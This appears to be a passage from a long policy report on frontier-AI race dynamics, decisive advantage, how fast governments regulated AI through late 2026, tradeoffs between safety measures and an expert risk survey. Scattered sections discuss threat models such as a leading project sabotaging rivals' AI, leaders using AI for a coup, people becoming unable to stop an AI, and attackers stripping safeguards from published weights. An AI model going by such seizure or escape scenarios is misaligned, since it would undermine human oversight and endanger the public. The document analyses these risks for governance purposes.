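A short lead could be enough to give one AI project a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that rivals in past technology races were usually a few months to a few years apart. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less time than that, one project would probably finish before the next had started. Gan's 18-month takeoff is slower, but half of the progress happens in about the last three months. A follower four months behind would be less than halfway through when the leader finished.

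The leader could then make its lead permanent by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects, which is the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive. Software is easy to copy and can spread in minutes, so the leader would not need to conquer anyone or build a large army first.

Other ways of using the lead are slower. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but this monopoly gave it less influence than it might seem. The United States did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin, partly because it had only about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and partly because American leaders did not want to start another world war.

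Production would matter for AI weapons too. In a simple model of combat that the engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, an army's strength equals the quality of its units times the square of their number. An army with a third as many drones as its opponent would need drones nine times as effective to match it. The model assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy, which exaggerates the value of numbers in many real battles. Still, the number of drones a country can build depends on its factories and electricity, and China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. AI could eventually speed up construction, but new factories and power lines would take time even with perfect plans.

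Nuclear deterrence makes a decisive advantage very hard to achieve. Suppose a country faces 600 warheads, about as many as China had in 2025, and has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, six would still get through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all of them, it would need about a 99.98 percent chance of stopping each one, if the failures are independent. It could not test such a defense realistically before relying on it. AI might instead help find and destroy the weapons before launch, but a single hidden submarine could defeat that plan.

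A country can also be far ahead and still lose a limited war. The United States had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan, but they were willing to fight for their own country for longer than American voters would support a war abroad. A weaker country may also take something too small for the stronger one to risk a major war over. Aschenbrenner's example, the 1991 Gulf War, favored the side with better technology because the coalition had a limited aim and faced a regular army in open desert.

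Followers would also keep dangerous abilities. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A leader six months ahead in hacking may have better attacks and defenses, but it still has to protect every hospital and power company from a rival that needs only one way in.

### From a better model to a dominant company

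A lead could also bring economic power, because the leader can sell the best model and spend the profit on more compute to build the next one. Britain gained this kind of power by industrializing first. It produced almost a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1870, but only about 14 percent in 1913, after the United States and Germany had caught up. Britain's lead lasted for decades, but a company four months ahead has much less time before a cheaper competitor can do most of the same work, unless customers find it hard to switch or a few months make a large difference to them.

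A market crash could reduce the number of AI companies even if none of them built a better model. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like past railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After a financial panic in 1893, railroads with about a quarter of US track went bankrupt. Bankers reorganized and merged many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

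Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy report that America's biggest technology companies were on course to spend about $670 billion on AI data centers in 2026, or roughly 2 percent of the country's economic output. If the income from AI disappointed investors, developers that rent their compute would be in trouble first. A developer that owed $50 billion a year for compute and earned $30 billion would have to raise $20 billion a year to keep operating. Google, by contrast, could pay for its AI research with advertising revenue, keep using its own chips, and buy a failing rival's models or hire that rival's researchers.

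A crash could also help newcomers. Bankrupt owners would sell chips cheaply, much as the telecommunications crash of 2001 left cheap fiber-optic cable for later internet companies. But chips lose value much faster than railroad track or cable, so newcomers would have only a few years to benefit. The largest firms might be hurt as well, since they are making most of the investment. Wheeler's argument is most convincing if the crash ruins companies that rent compute but spares those that own it.

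### What would settle the question

The gap between leaders and followers needs a better measure than months of delay on public tests. Several times a year, evaluators would have to give the same private tests to the best released and unreleased models from American and Chinese developers. They should report both the delay in months and the difference in ability, because if everyone began progressing twice as fast and the delay stayed at four months, the gap in ability would double.

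METR could repeat its experiment with the leader's best internal model and the follower's best model, using research that takes weeks and requires new ideas. That would show how much the lead speeds up the leader's research. Researchers could also measure copying by recording how long followers take to match a new ability when the leader publishes its method, releases the model or keeps both secret. If the leader consistently gains more from its extra speed than followers gain from copying, a lead of a few months could become a lasting one. If followers keep closing the gap even when leaders hide their work, there would be much less reason to fear a runaway leader.

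Epoch AI's estimates would be more useful for judging whether more compute buys a lasting lead if developers disclosed how much compute they use for research, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. For military power, the most useful figure would be how long it takes to turn a new AI ability into a weapon that an army has in large numbers, compared with how long a rival needs to copy the ability or find a defense. For economic power, it would be the share of its profit that a leader keeps once a rival sells a comparable model.

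## How fast governments have acted

The lead in AI can change hands within weeks, while laws and treaties usually take years. The theory of gridlock predicts that governments will act late even when most of their members agree that a problem exists. The record up to December 2026 partly supports this. But some governments passed rules within a year or two, and some of the delay happened because a government did not want a rule, rather than because of gridlock.

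### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for companies that make or use "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| August 1, 2024 | The law enters into force |
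| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can start fining developers of these models; original date for most high-risk duties |
| December 2, 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | New date for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices |

The law took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, and most high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. For frontier developers, the more relevant delay starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, so lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Those duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and fines became possible a year after that. At the slower of METR's two trends, a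 doubling every seven months, AI's time horizon would have grown about 24-fold during those 32 months.

The EU took about eight months to postpone the high-risk duties, a fifth of the time that the original law took. The Commission proposed the change on November 19, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*), partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. EU governments adopted it on June 29, 2026 (Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026)). It entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied, according to the law firm Cooley.

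The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, had to approve both laws, so the number of bodies that could block them cannot explain the difference. Moving a date is simpler than writing a whole law, and the August deadline forced a decision. Most lawmakers also agreed on the direction of the changes. Agence Europe reports that the Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups on the other side complained that the changes did not go far enough.

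According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. When the harm is obvious and few politicians will defend the product, Europe can therefore impose a new ban in about a year. It was slow on high-risk systems partly by choice, because a majority worried more about the cost of the rules than about the delay.

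### The United States

American politicians disagree about what the rules for AI should be and which level of government should set them. The second dispute concerns federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them.

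States have moved faster than Congress. California's legislature took up its first major bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the legislature took up SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties starting in January 2027.

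Congress had many AI proposals in 2026 but agreed on none before the November elections. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). A Senate draft reported in September went further and would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the June draft, it would override state laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee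 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

This looks like the war of attrition that Alesina and Drazen described. Supporters of strict rules and supporters of light ones can both want a national law and still hold out over how much power the states must give up for it. The states would now give up less, since the 2025 proposal would have blocked their laws for ten years and the June draft would block them for three.

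### Trump's changing position

Trump can veto a bill, so his view matters as much as the vote count in Congress. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Fifteen days later he signed the voluntary White House Accord. On October 4 he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). At its first meeting, the group commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, and asked the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up ways of reporting incidents (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

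In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In two months he went from dismissing the danger to accepting that someone should manage it, but he did not commit to a binding law. Until the autumn, the lack of a federal law was due partly to gridlock and partly to the president not wanting one.

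### What the election money bought

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation spent heavily on the November elections through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry's influence. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

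The largest group on the industry side, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its biggest donors. Anthropic gave $40 million to an organization in the rival network, Public First. Two frontier developers, or people close to them, therefore financed opposite sides, so the industry was not united against regulation.

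The most expensive fight was a June primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. The spending against Bores may have helped defeat him, but it did not elect an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had picked. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of a strong year for Democrats, and most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost.

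### What the elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 of 100 Senate seats and 261 of 435 House seats. He expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act and requires the most powerful models to be tested and approved.

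With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the Senate's procedure for delaying a bill indefinitely. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. The elections made it much easier to reach 60 votes, but overriding a veto remains hard, so a strong law still depends on Trump's signature. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, but says that nothing is certain.

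Voters may slow AI before Congress does. They went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures held on the same day. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term construction bans could affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data center capacity. The votes were mostly about local matters rather than catastrophic risk, and developers can build elsewhere, but the results could still limit compute before any federal safety law takes effect.

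### Declarations without deadlines

By the end of 2026, three years of United Nations work on AI had produced a panel and a forum, but no binding rule. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body in 2023, and governments agreed on a Global Digital Compact in 2024. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025)). Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the 40-member panel, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026. The panel warned that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments’ ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

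On November 23, 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The deadline is useful because it makes it easier to see if governments fail to act, but he cannot make them meet it.

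Smaller groups have acted faster by promising less. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

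The United States and China have discussed AI but put little in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included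 this.

An unwritten promise can still reassure a rival, but the two sides may remember it differently, and neither can cite a text if the other breaks it. The Biden administration put a narrower promise in writing in November 2024, when the White House published a statement that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Britain wants to turn such statements into a common text. It will lead the G20 in 2027, and on November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Unlike the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China, but its declarations are not binding. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before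 a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for an international agreement of this kind, which is among the slowest to reach, could delay a law that Britain could pass alone.

### How long binding rules took in the past

Earlier dangers show how much the speed can vary.

| Case | Warning or crisis | Binding rule in force | Time |
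|---|---|---|---|
| American bank rescue | Lehman Brothers fails, September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 days |
| Duty to report nuclear accidents | Chernobyl disaster, April 26, 1986 | October 27, 1986 | 6 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test, March 1954 | October 10, 1963 | 9.6 years |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | Scientists' warning, June 1974 | January 1, 1989 | 14.5 years |
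| Autonomous weapons | UN talks begin, May 2014 | None | 12.5 years so far |

How long a treaty took depends on when one starts counting. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating on nuclear tests in 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect underground explosions. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, they dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished the text in ten days in July 1963. In both cases, most of the time passed before governments wanted a treaty, and they negotiated fairly quickly once they did.

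The faster agreements had narrow requirements. The test ban needed no inspectors because each side could detect most of the other's nuclear explosions in the air from outside its territory. Few governments had to agree on the ban, and they gave up little because they could keep testing underground. The Montreal Protocol at first covered only eight chemicals, and members can tighten limits on those chemicals by a two-thirds vote without another round of ratification. DuPont, the largest producer, had come to support international limits by 1986.

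A narrow rule can also miss much of the danger. Most of the world's nuclear tests took place after the test ban, and the arms race continued. An AI treaty that covered only what satellites can see might similarly limit new data centers but not algorithmic improvements.

The talks on autonomous weapons have lacked these advantages. They take place under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Software can make an ordinary drone autonomous, so a ban is hard to check. The armies that would have to give up such weapons also want to use them. In 2023 Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. On November 24, 2026, he was still asking governments to start negotiating one, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

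Governments can avoid a consensus rule by negotiating outside the forum that imposes it. In October 1996 Canada invited other countries to negotiate a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the official talks. They signed a treaty 14 months later, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The Paris Call also avoids the need for consensus at the risk of leaving out major powers. Every country that joined the landmine treaty helped landmine victims, but a limit on frontier AI would do little if the United States and China stayed out.

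Rules on frontier AI have one advantage over most of these cases, because two countries host most of the leading developers, but compliance would be much harder to verify. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a study by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that China cannot accept a treaty that gives outsiders access to secret model weights and training methods, while the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. As with the test ban, governments could begin with promises that each side can check without such access. One might be a duty to report incidents, at least those visible from outside.

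### Does the world need a crisis?

Chatham House concludes that rapid global action on AI may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. In a crisis, leaders have less time to argue, vetoes weaken and coordination looks more attractive. The study's examples of possible AI crises include frozen financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross a red line.

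It does not claim that a crisis is enough. In its account, the response to the 2008 financial crisis worked because the crash hurt all the major economies, experts understood how it spread, central banks and the G20 already existed, and officials had emergency powers. The 2017 WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganized how it responds to cyberattacks, but the attack led to few international rules because no institution had the job of making them. Covid killed millions of people but produced little lasting cooperation. Governments disputed its origin and blamed each other, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

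Governments might respond to an AI crisis more as they did to Covid than to the 2008 financial crisis. If AI agents attacked hospitals in several countries, investigators might need months to learn who had built them and whether anyone had ordered the attacks. Meanwhile, each government could blame a rival. Governments would be more likely to cooperate after a failure that plainly hurt every large economy and had an obvious technical cause.

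Even in the successful cases, governments took simple measures quickly but needed much longer to adopt preventive ones. American lawmakers funded a bank rescue within 18 days of Lehman's failure but took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, their main reform of financial regulation. Six months after Chernobyl, the Soviet Union and other countries agreed to report nuclear accidents, but the convention on the safety of nuclear power plants took effect only in 1996, ten years after the disaster. After an AI crisis, governments might therefore require incident reports within months but take years to set rules on how to train dangerous models.

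Governments have also acted without a crisis. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had placed one there. Neither superpower badly wanted such weapons, so both gave up little by agreeing, and the treaty is a weak precedent for giving up a lead in AI. California also passed SB 53 without a catastrophe, but fewer parties can block a state law than a global agreement.

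The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident was a small test of Chatham House's argument. Within weeks it had prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to push for adding language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*), but it had not led to a federal law by the elections. Its minimal damage may not have been enough to weaken any vetoes, or Congress may have needed more time.

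### If the first crisis cannot be reversed

After Chernobyl and the financial crisis, governments could still learn from what had gone wrong. They might not be able to if people could no longer stop an AI, or if a ruler had used AI to take permanent power. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, may never produce a single shocking event that forces anyone to act.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year of an irreversible AI crisis, and one in ten serious AI crises is irreversible. If governments wait for the first serious crisis before acting, there is a 10 percent chance that it is irreversible, whenever it comes. If it is reversible and they then need two years to put a rule in force, there is a further 4 percent chance of an irreversible crisis in that time. The total risk is about 14 percent. If they start immediately and need five years, the risk is just under 10 percent. In this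 example, starting before a crisis is safer as long as the rule takes less than about seven years to put in force.

The example assumes that a rule ends the danger and is equally good in both cases. Lawmakers might learn from a crisis which rule works, which would favor waiting. Early rules might also fail for the reasons Collingridge gave. But a rule written in a panic could be worse than either an early rule or a carefully written late one.

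Chatham House's advice to prepare applies whether or not governments need a crisis before they act. It wants them to draft treaties in advance and leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement, for when they approve them. Existing bodies could extend their emergency procedures to AI, beginning with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. In the example, cutting the delay after a crisis from two years to six months would lower the total risk from about 14 to 11 percent. Only precautions taken before the first crisis could reduce the 10 percent chance that it is irreversible.

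## Measures against one danger that worsen another

Some measures against one danger would make another worse. For example, merging every frontier developer into a single government project would end the race between them but give one government control of the technology.

### How the dangers feed each other

Competition makes it harder to pass laws, partly because opponents of a rule can say that it would help a rival. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in the race with China. President Trump accepts guardrails only if they do not leave the United States far behind China. These statements are good evidence that rivalry affects the debate, though some opponents of regulation might still oppose it if China had no AI industry.

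Without laws, the race goes unrestrained. A developer may do less alone than it says it would accept under a common rule, as Anthropic's 14-day wait before capabilities research illustrates. No government has yet limited the speed of frontier development, so the claim that a law would slow the race is still conjecture, though models such as Gan's support it.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that AI wealth buys influence over the law. AI money backed both sides in the 2026 elections, and its effect was unclear. Lobbying may work better than campaign spending because voters rarely see it. In the informed opinion of one expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues, the AI race was increasing lobbying for deregulation and letting the largest developers set standards in practice.

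Saeri and colleagues warn that developers and governments, the two groups that experts hold most responsible for managing AI risks, could weaken together. Competition puts a careful developer at a disadvantage, so it may press for weaker rules, which then make competition fiercer. This loop is plausible, but its strength is unknown, and a weak loop adds little. Suppose racing increases by 10 percent, which delays legislation enough to add another 2 percent. If each further round is also a fifth of the one before, the total increase is 12.5 percent. If each round is instead nine-tenths of the one before, the total is 100 percent.

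In the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race between fewer developers is less dangerous, so concentrating the industry can make a catastrophe less likely. This is why several measures against racing also concentrate power.

### An agreement among companies to slow down

If the leading developers all delayed their next models by six months, none of them would fall behind the others. But American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a court might treat a joint delay as such an agreement. The developers' concern for safety may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept the dangers of competition as a defense.

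Competition law is strict about agreements between rivals for good reason. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW 875 million euros for colluding with Daimler, which escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. The three carmakers had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on doing so. AI developers could similarly agree not to compete on safety and call the agreement a safety measure.

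A slowdown can also protect incumbents. Suppose a follower is four months behind the leaders. If only the leaders pause for six months, the follower overtakes them, so the leaders will want the pause to apply to everyone. If it does, the follower stays four months behind for as long as the pause lasts.

A limit on capability would be fairer to developers who are behind, because the leaders would have to stop at the limit while the others caught up. But more developers would then be level when the limit rose, which could make the next race more dangerous. Raising the limit in small steps, each with its own safety conditions, would give developers less to gain from racing after each step.

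Governments can make a narrow agreement between companies legal. In the United States, the Defense Production Act already gives companies a defense against competition lawsuits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. In 2020 FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used this provision to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the Covid pandemic. A similar agreement for AI could let companies coordinate on testing and pauses, but not on prices or customers. Officials should attend the meetings, and the agreement should expire unless the government can show that it still improves safety.

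### One national or international project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. A single project would remove the race within a country. In Gan's model, a developer with no rivals would go as slowly as developers under a common rule.

A single AI project would end the race to build advanced AI only if it had no rivals anywhere. An American project would still compete with China, and it might make the race worse by convincing Chinese leaders that the US government was seeking a decisive advantage. It would also concentrate power, because a president who controlled the country's only frontier AI could use it for a coup without having to fear a competitor's AI.

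An international project could reduce both problems by sharing control. Suppose five countries run it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of coming under a leader who would abuse the AI. If any member can use the AI alone, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one such leader has access to it. If all five have to approve each use, abuse would require five such leaders, and the chance of that is 0.001 percent.

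Requiring all members to agree before stopping the system would be dangerous in an emergency, so any single member should be able to stop it. A member could then try to win concessions by threatening to do so, but a temporary halt is easier to reverse than a seizure of power. The rules also need physical backing, because if all the data centers were in one country, its leader could send the other members' staff home and take over. The members could reduce this risk by dividing the chips among several countries and making each site depend on the others.

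The hardest step may be getting the leading country to share what it has. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. A country that leads in AI might similarly want to see inspections work before it shares its models, while its rivals might refuse inspections until it shares them.

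### Denying a rival chips

Export controls can lengthen the leading country's advantage and give it more time for safety work. If the rival is a dictatorship, the controls may also keep a powerful tool of repression from its government. But they can make the rival more hostile, and in the worst case lead it to attack before it falls further behind.

The United States imposed a much harsher embargo on Japan in July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. It froze Japan's assets, which cut off most of the country's oil. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its leaders expected their reserves to last about two years. They attacked in December, while their navy still had fuel. China needs chips less urgently than Japan needed oil, because the chips it already owns keep working and it can make more itself. The Japanese case still shows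 how denying a resource can turn a dispute into Powell's commitment problem.

Export controls on chips can also make a later agreement harder to verify. American companies know how many chips they export, but outsiders have more trouble counting the chips China makes for itself. If the controls speed up Chinese production, inspectors may eventually have to look for chips that no exporter has recorded.

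The size and speed of the shift in power matter more than the restriction itself. In the two-period example, the declining country attacked only when its power was about to fall steeply. Controls that stop a rival from catching up are therefore less provocative than controls that try to leave it far behind. The United States could also offer to sell chips for data centers that inspectors may visit. This would give China a reason to accept inspections, but it would also reduce the lead the controls were meant to protect.

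### Open publication of models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can later cut off the people who have downloaded them. Users do not depend on one company's goodwill, and outside researchers can search the model for hidden loyalties. But publishing weights spreads power less than it seems to, because running a large model for millions of people still takes a lot of compute, most of which belongs to a few companies.

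Publishing a finished AI model may not slow the race, because the developer can still keep its methods and its next model secret. In Gan's model, sharing every capability finding at once would slow the race.

The main risk of making a model's weights public is misuse. Suppose 100 million people use a model, one in 10 million of them wants to commit a mass attack, and each of these ten has a 1 percent chance of succeeding with the model's help. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 10 percent. A company that runs the model on its own servers, with safeguards that stop 95 percent of such attempts, would lower this to about 0.5 percent, but attackers can remove the safeguards if the weights are public.

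*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* doubts that investing in defenses would solve this, especially for biological weapons. Publishing a model is easier to justify when defenders can prepare for its abilities. A developer could wait to publish a model until defenders had used it to find and fix software flaws. It could also leave dangerous biology out of the training data, which would be harder for users to undo than a trained refusal. If a model is too dangerous to publish, independent researchers in several countries could study it on the developer's servers. This would spread oversight, but it would do less to spread power than publishing would, because the developer could still withdraw access.

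### Emergency powers for regulators

An official with the power to stop a training run could act within hours, while a new law usually takes years. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the American aviation regulator grounded the model within three days. It had not done so after the first crash, less than five months earlier, so an agency with such power may not use it in time.

Officials can also misuse such powers. One of the two courts in the dispute over Claude found that the American government had done so. A president who could shut down any AI company by declaring an emergency might first shut down one that refused to help with a coup.

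The safest emergency power is the power to stop an AI system without taking it over. An aviation regulator can ground a plane without gaining the right to fly it, and an AI regulator could likewise order a developer to pause a model without gaining access to it or the ability to change its instructions. A hostile official could still use pauses to help a favored competitor, so a court should review each order within days and the regulator should publish its reasons.

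An expiry date on emergency powers helps only if someone other than the holder of those powers decides on renewal. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents have kept one over Iran in force since 1979. For AI, the legislature should have to approve any extension. Chatham House recommends standing channels between technical experts and policymakers, which could also help legislators and judges tell a real emergency from a pretext.

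### What 272 experts expected

Most of these measures reduce one danger but risk concentrating power, so it matters which danger is harder to reverse. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, offers some evidence. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

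Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

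Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than 100 billion dollars, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. When a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to score the worst one, according to MIT FutureTech, which led the study. A loss of more than 100 billion dollars without any deaths therefore counted as catastrophic, as did human extinction. An authoritarian takeover of one country counted as "severe", one level lower.

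| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Between 5 and 10% |

Mitigation reduced the estimated risk from competition by more than half, but the estimated risk from centralization by only about two-fifths. One expert explained that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". Others pointed to advantages that each make the next easier to get: large developers can buy compute more cheaply, access to good models helps them build better ones, and commercial success brings political power.

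The safeguards that experts had in mind may also have suited this danger poorly. One expert noted that pragmatic mitigations target safety rather than market power, and that competition authorities move slowly. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the study, suggests that such problems may call for competition policy and labor protections as well as safeguards on models.

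Some experts thought the race would be easier to calm. One argued that developers all want to avoid an AI version of the Three Mile Island accident, because the public backlash would hurt them too. They could form a jointly owned insurance company, use it to police each other, and share safety research. The expert was less confident about calming rivalry between countries.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

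The estimates are what a large group of specialists believed after reading each other's arguments, not measured frequencies. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms, but a factor of ten would reduce an estimate of 17 percent to less than 2 percent.

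The study cannot establish that centralization is a bigger danger than competition, because the 95 percent confidence intervals largely overlap, at 12.1 to 24.8 percent for centralization and 12.0 to 21.6 percent for competition. The difference in how the estimates responded to mitigation is more notable. Centralization started slightly higher but fell less, even though higher estimates have more room to fall. However, partly different groups of experts rated the two risks. The instructions also did not say which mitigations to assume, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few more tests, and the study cannot show which of the five measures would work.

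The percentages also cannot be added together, because the risks overlap. One expert put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent because it directly causes other harms, especially racing. A disaster caused by an unregulated race would count as both a governance failure and a racing catastrophe. Taken at face value, the business-as-usual figures imply about an 18 percent chance of at least one catastrophe if the three risks always occur together and about a 49 percent chance if they never do. The experts also answered before the rapid progress of 2026, the Hugging Face incident and the White House Accord, any of which might have changed their estimates.

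### How different views would order the measures

People who worry about different dangers have not all ranked these five measures, but their arguments imply which ones they would put first and last.

| View | Would favor most | Would favor least |
|---|---|---|
| Halt frontier AI (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) | International limits, enforced through control of chips | Open publication and a national project |
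| Keep a democratic lead (Aschenbrenner, Anthropic) | Denying rivals chips | Open publication of the best models |
| Cooperate with rivals (*Against racing to AGI*) | An international agreement to slow down | A national project to win the race |
| Prevent a seizure of power (Forethought) | Several projects that check each other | A single project or emergency powers without checks |
| Keep AI open (Andreessen) | Open publication | A joint slowdown or a single project |

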